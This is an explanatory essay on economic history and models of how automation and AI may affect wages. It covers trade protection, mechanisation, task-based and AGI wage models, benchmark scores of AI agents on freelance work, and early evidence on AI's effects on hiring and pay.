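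Standard trade models allow for a similar loss when industries have economies of scale. In Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's model without intermediate goods, adding economies of scale raises Germany's gain from trade from 12.7% to 17.6% but cuts Greece's from 16.3% to 4.7%, because the two countries specialise in different industries. In theory, a country that gives up enough of its industries with economies of scale can lose overall from trade.

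French history provides some of the best evidence that protection can help an industry grow. During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting and blockades made British goods harder to obtain in some parts of France than in others. Réka Juhász found in 2018 that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the regions that became better protected from British competition, and that the difference lasted for decades after the wars ended.

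But isolation was not enough to produce industry. After two centuries with little trade, Japan still spun cotton by hand and made iron by methods resembling those of fifteenth-century Europe. Imported cotton cloth and yarn then pushed as much as a fifth of its workforce out of cotton production. Japan nevertheless adopted mechanical spinning and modern metalworking within a few decades, even though foreign governments kept its tariffs low. Trade probably delayed industry in some places, but other conditions must have mattered too, including whether a country's government could bring in foreign technology.

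### Why machines and specialisation are hard to separate

Dividing a craft into simple steps makes it easier to mechanise. A machine that only stitches leather repeats one motion, while a machine that made a whole shoe would also have to cut, shape and finish the leather. Smith gave such inventions as one reason the division of labour raises output. American factories probably divided many jobs this way without powered machines, which then gave inventors simpler tasks to automate.

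Machines also need large markets. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 coins a year and saves one coin per shirt. A workshop that sells 300 shirts a year would lose 700 coins by buying it, while one that sells 5,000 would gain 4,000. If a railway lets the first workshop sell 5,000 as well, the machine becomes worth buying, although neither the machine nor the wage has changed. British cotton mills found a large market abroad.

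The steam locomotive both saved labour and expanded trade. It replaced the labour of carters and boatmen, but most of the gain that Hornbeck and Rotemberg found came from larger markets rather than cheaper transport. Without new machines, the nineteenth century would have had no railways or steamships to connect producers to distant buyers, and if producers had been able to sell only to local customers, many of the machines would not have had enough work to justify their cost.

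## Does the record show what AI will do to wages?

The record since 1820 shows that pay can rise a lot while machines take over most tasks and people move to the rest. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could do every task, since no economy has run out of work that only people could do. In economists' models, wages usually keep rising as long as enough tasks need people and investment keeps pace with automation. Once machines can do everything, wages could rise or fall. A large share of paid work is still beyond AI, but that share is shrinking quickly.

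### The argument from history

Tabarrok's essay gives the optimistic case. Machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers still receive a large share of income, and their pay has risen many times over. When machines made one product cheaper, people had more to spend on others that still needed workers. Sometimes the mechanised trade itself grew. The printing press removed most of the labour of producing a book, but book sales rose so much that far more people could work as authors.

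Tabarrok overstates how stable labour's share has been. It rose in Britain in the twentieth century and has fallen in the United States since 2000. But his argument doesn't depend on a constant share. Anyone in 1800 who foresaw how many tasks machines would take over might have expected labour's share to fall close to zero, but it never did.

He also argues that AI would not be different just because it could be better than most workers at everything, since less able workers have already faced such rivals. Population growth, cities, transport and telecommunications added tens or hundreds of millions of people to the average worker's labour market, many of them more able, and less able workers' incomes still rose. Comparative advantage explains why. Someone who could excel at both university teaching and assembly-line work cannot do both at once, so the assembly-line job is left for somebody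 else.

### When a worker can be copied

The main reply to the comparative advantage argument is that a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the chips and electricity, whereas a talented person's time is limited. No employer would pay a worker more than the cost of enough copies to do the same job. Comparative advantage may still give the worker something to do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage.

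Whether copying workers with machines lowers pay depends on what else is scarce. In the earlier example, Ada can bake 120 loaves or sew 60 shirts in ten days, and Ben can bake 40 loaves or sew 10 shirts. If engineers build a few machines that work exactly as well as Ada, each rents for 120 loaves per ten days, because that is what it can bake, and Ben still earns 40. His pay cannot exceed a third of a machine's rent, but the rent is high enough that this limit does not reduce his pay.

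Now suppose anyone can build and run another machine for 30 loaves, but the number of ovens is limited. The machines' owners compete for ovens until the rent of an oven reaches 90 loaves. Ben can bake only 40 loaves, so he can't pay the rent and has to sew instead. He still has work, but a machine can sew a shirt for half a loaf, so his ten shirts earn him only five loaves, an eighth of his former pay.

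Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with computing power, including physical work through machines that computers control. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing food and energy. He calls other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, supplementary.

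As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. For workers who compete directly with AI, the wage becomes:

wage = output from one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If a unit of computing power produces $2 of output an hour and replacing an accountant takes 15 units, the accountant earns $30 an hour. Adding more computers does not change that wage. Output keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of output tends to zero.

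Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to replace a person, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. Labour's share would fall sooner if AI needed less.

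Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. This argument fails if the zone needs land or minerals that the AI economy also uses, just as Ben needed an oven. Restrepo is also comparing wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, so the argument doesn't guarantee that pay would exceed today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make a similar point, and add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of their work.

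Trammell shows that wages could keep growing even after full automation. He argues that employers might still hire people if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that could do so much would be valuable and its owner could charge a lot for it.

The table applies three of his formulas to an economy with one unit of labour and more and more machinery. In all three, machines can produce everything without people.

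| Units of machinery | Wage if people and machines still help each other | Wage if machines replace people perfectly | Wage if they also share fixed natural resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in every column. In the first column, workers end up with about 1% of income but earn 50 times as much as at the start, because output has grown so much. A falling labour share therefore does not necessarily mean that wages will fall.

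### How fast can automation go before wages fall?

Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation and investment and simulate four futures. As in the worked example of the task model, automation can lower wages while the amount of capital is fixed, and building more machines raises wages again.

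| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

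With the paper's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds in a collapse, from about 1.4 to 0.5. The size of that fall deserves little weight because, as Trammell argues, assumptions as reasonable as Korinek and Suh's could put the final wage almost anywhere.

The speed of automation affects wages even if some tasks always need people. Korinek and Suh derive formulas for long-run wage growth at different yearly rates of automation. Their calibration gives these results.

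| Automation rate | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 1.7% (Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 1950–2023) | 3.4% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9%. Between 9% and 18%, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth because investment cannot keep up. Above 18%, labour stops being scarce and wages collapse. These thresholds depend on a generous assumption that investment could eventually make the economy grow by 18% a year. If investment could sustain only 6% growth, wage growth would start to slow at an automation rate of 3% and stop at 6%. The rate since 1950 would have been well below even these thresholds. The American record therefore does not show what happens to wages when automation outpaces investment.

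Limited natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource such as minerals earns 10% of income, wages in their model peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

Jones and Tonetti expect change to be slower, because the tasks that people still perform hold back the rest. They calculate that if AI could do cognitive work worth a third of GDP with unlimited productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people must still decide what the computer should calculate. Deciding what to calculate is also a task, though, and AI may learn to do it.

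Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at the rate they have since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

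The simulations show growth and capital's share of income, which together imply the direction of wages. If people always keep 3% of tasks, labour's share eventually approaches 100%, although growth slows to about 0.5% a year, whereas if machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero. Yet at the historical rate of improvement, output follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so past growth is consistent with either outcome.

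### Is early industrial Britain a useful guide?

Acemoglu and Johnson take the handloom weavers as a warning that wages can rise in the long run without much helping the people alive at the time. They quote Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who write that by many estimates workers waited "longer than an average working lifetime" for wages to reflect higher productivity.

They also think AI could weaken workers' bargaining power by making it cheap to watch them minute by minute. Factories had a similar effect on weavers, who had controlled their own hours at home. But they think employers could choose instead to use AI to give workers better information for solving problems, which would make their work more valuable.

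Crafts objects to using the period as a model for AI. He finds that productivity grew slowly and labour's share of income changed little, so anyone looking for an example of rapid automation that badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere".

If he is right, Britain's experience is less alarming than the usual account of Engels' pause, but it cannot show that wages would recover from rapid automation, because automation was never rapid. The weavers are still a useful example of what can happen to one occupation when few others are hiring.

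### How much work is left for people?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

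The share of projects that AI could not do well enough therefore fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, or by 40%, in about a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages would collapse if machines took over the whole economy's remaining tasks that quickly. But the index covers only remote work, which leaves out nursing, building and much else. It also measures what AI can do, which firms may take years to put to use.

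Cost could slow automation. A 2024 study of computer vision, cited by Thompson and colleagues, estimated that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of AI in general is falling much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure doesn't include the cost of fitting AI into a particular workplace, which may fall more slowly.

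### Pay and hiring so far

The clearest early effects are on hiring, especially of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it, and the number of jobs changed more than pay did.

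*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish data to compare firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that had not adopted it, measuring each group's employment against its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters' employment had fallen 11% further below trend than non-adopters'. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Wages did not change, and the firms were too small to affect national employment.

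*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer contracts have ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Edlich and Slok (2026) find the opposite pattern, with lower pay and no loss of jobs, in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify occupations exposed to AI, and they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations after 2023. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which suggests that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

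That would be a large effect in so short a time, and AI may not have caused all of it. The estimated loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no significant loss. Wage growth stalled in 2025 for low-paid Americans in general, and the estimate may partly reflect that slowdown. The Danish study uses data on adoption by individual firms, so it is better evidence of how pay changes when an employer starts using AI.

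In these early results on AI, experienced workers have so far kept their jobs while employers hire fewer beginners. In telephone exchanges, by contrast, existing operators lost most and later entrants found other jobs. But a fall in hiring for one occupation does not show what happened to the people who would have been hired. The lasting effect on their pay could be small if they find similar work elsewhere, but if AI reduces hiring there too, they may have as few alternatives as the weavers did.
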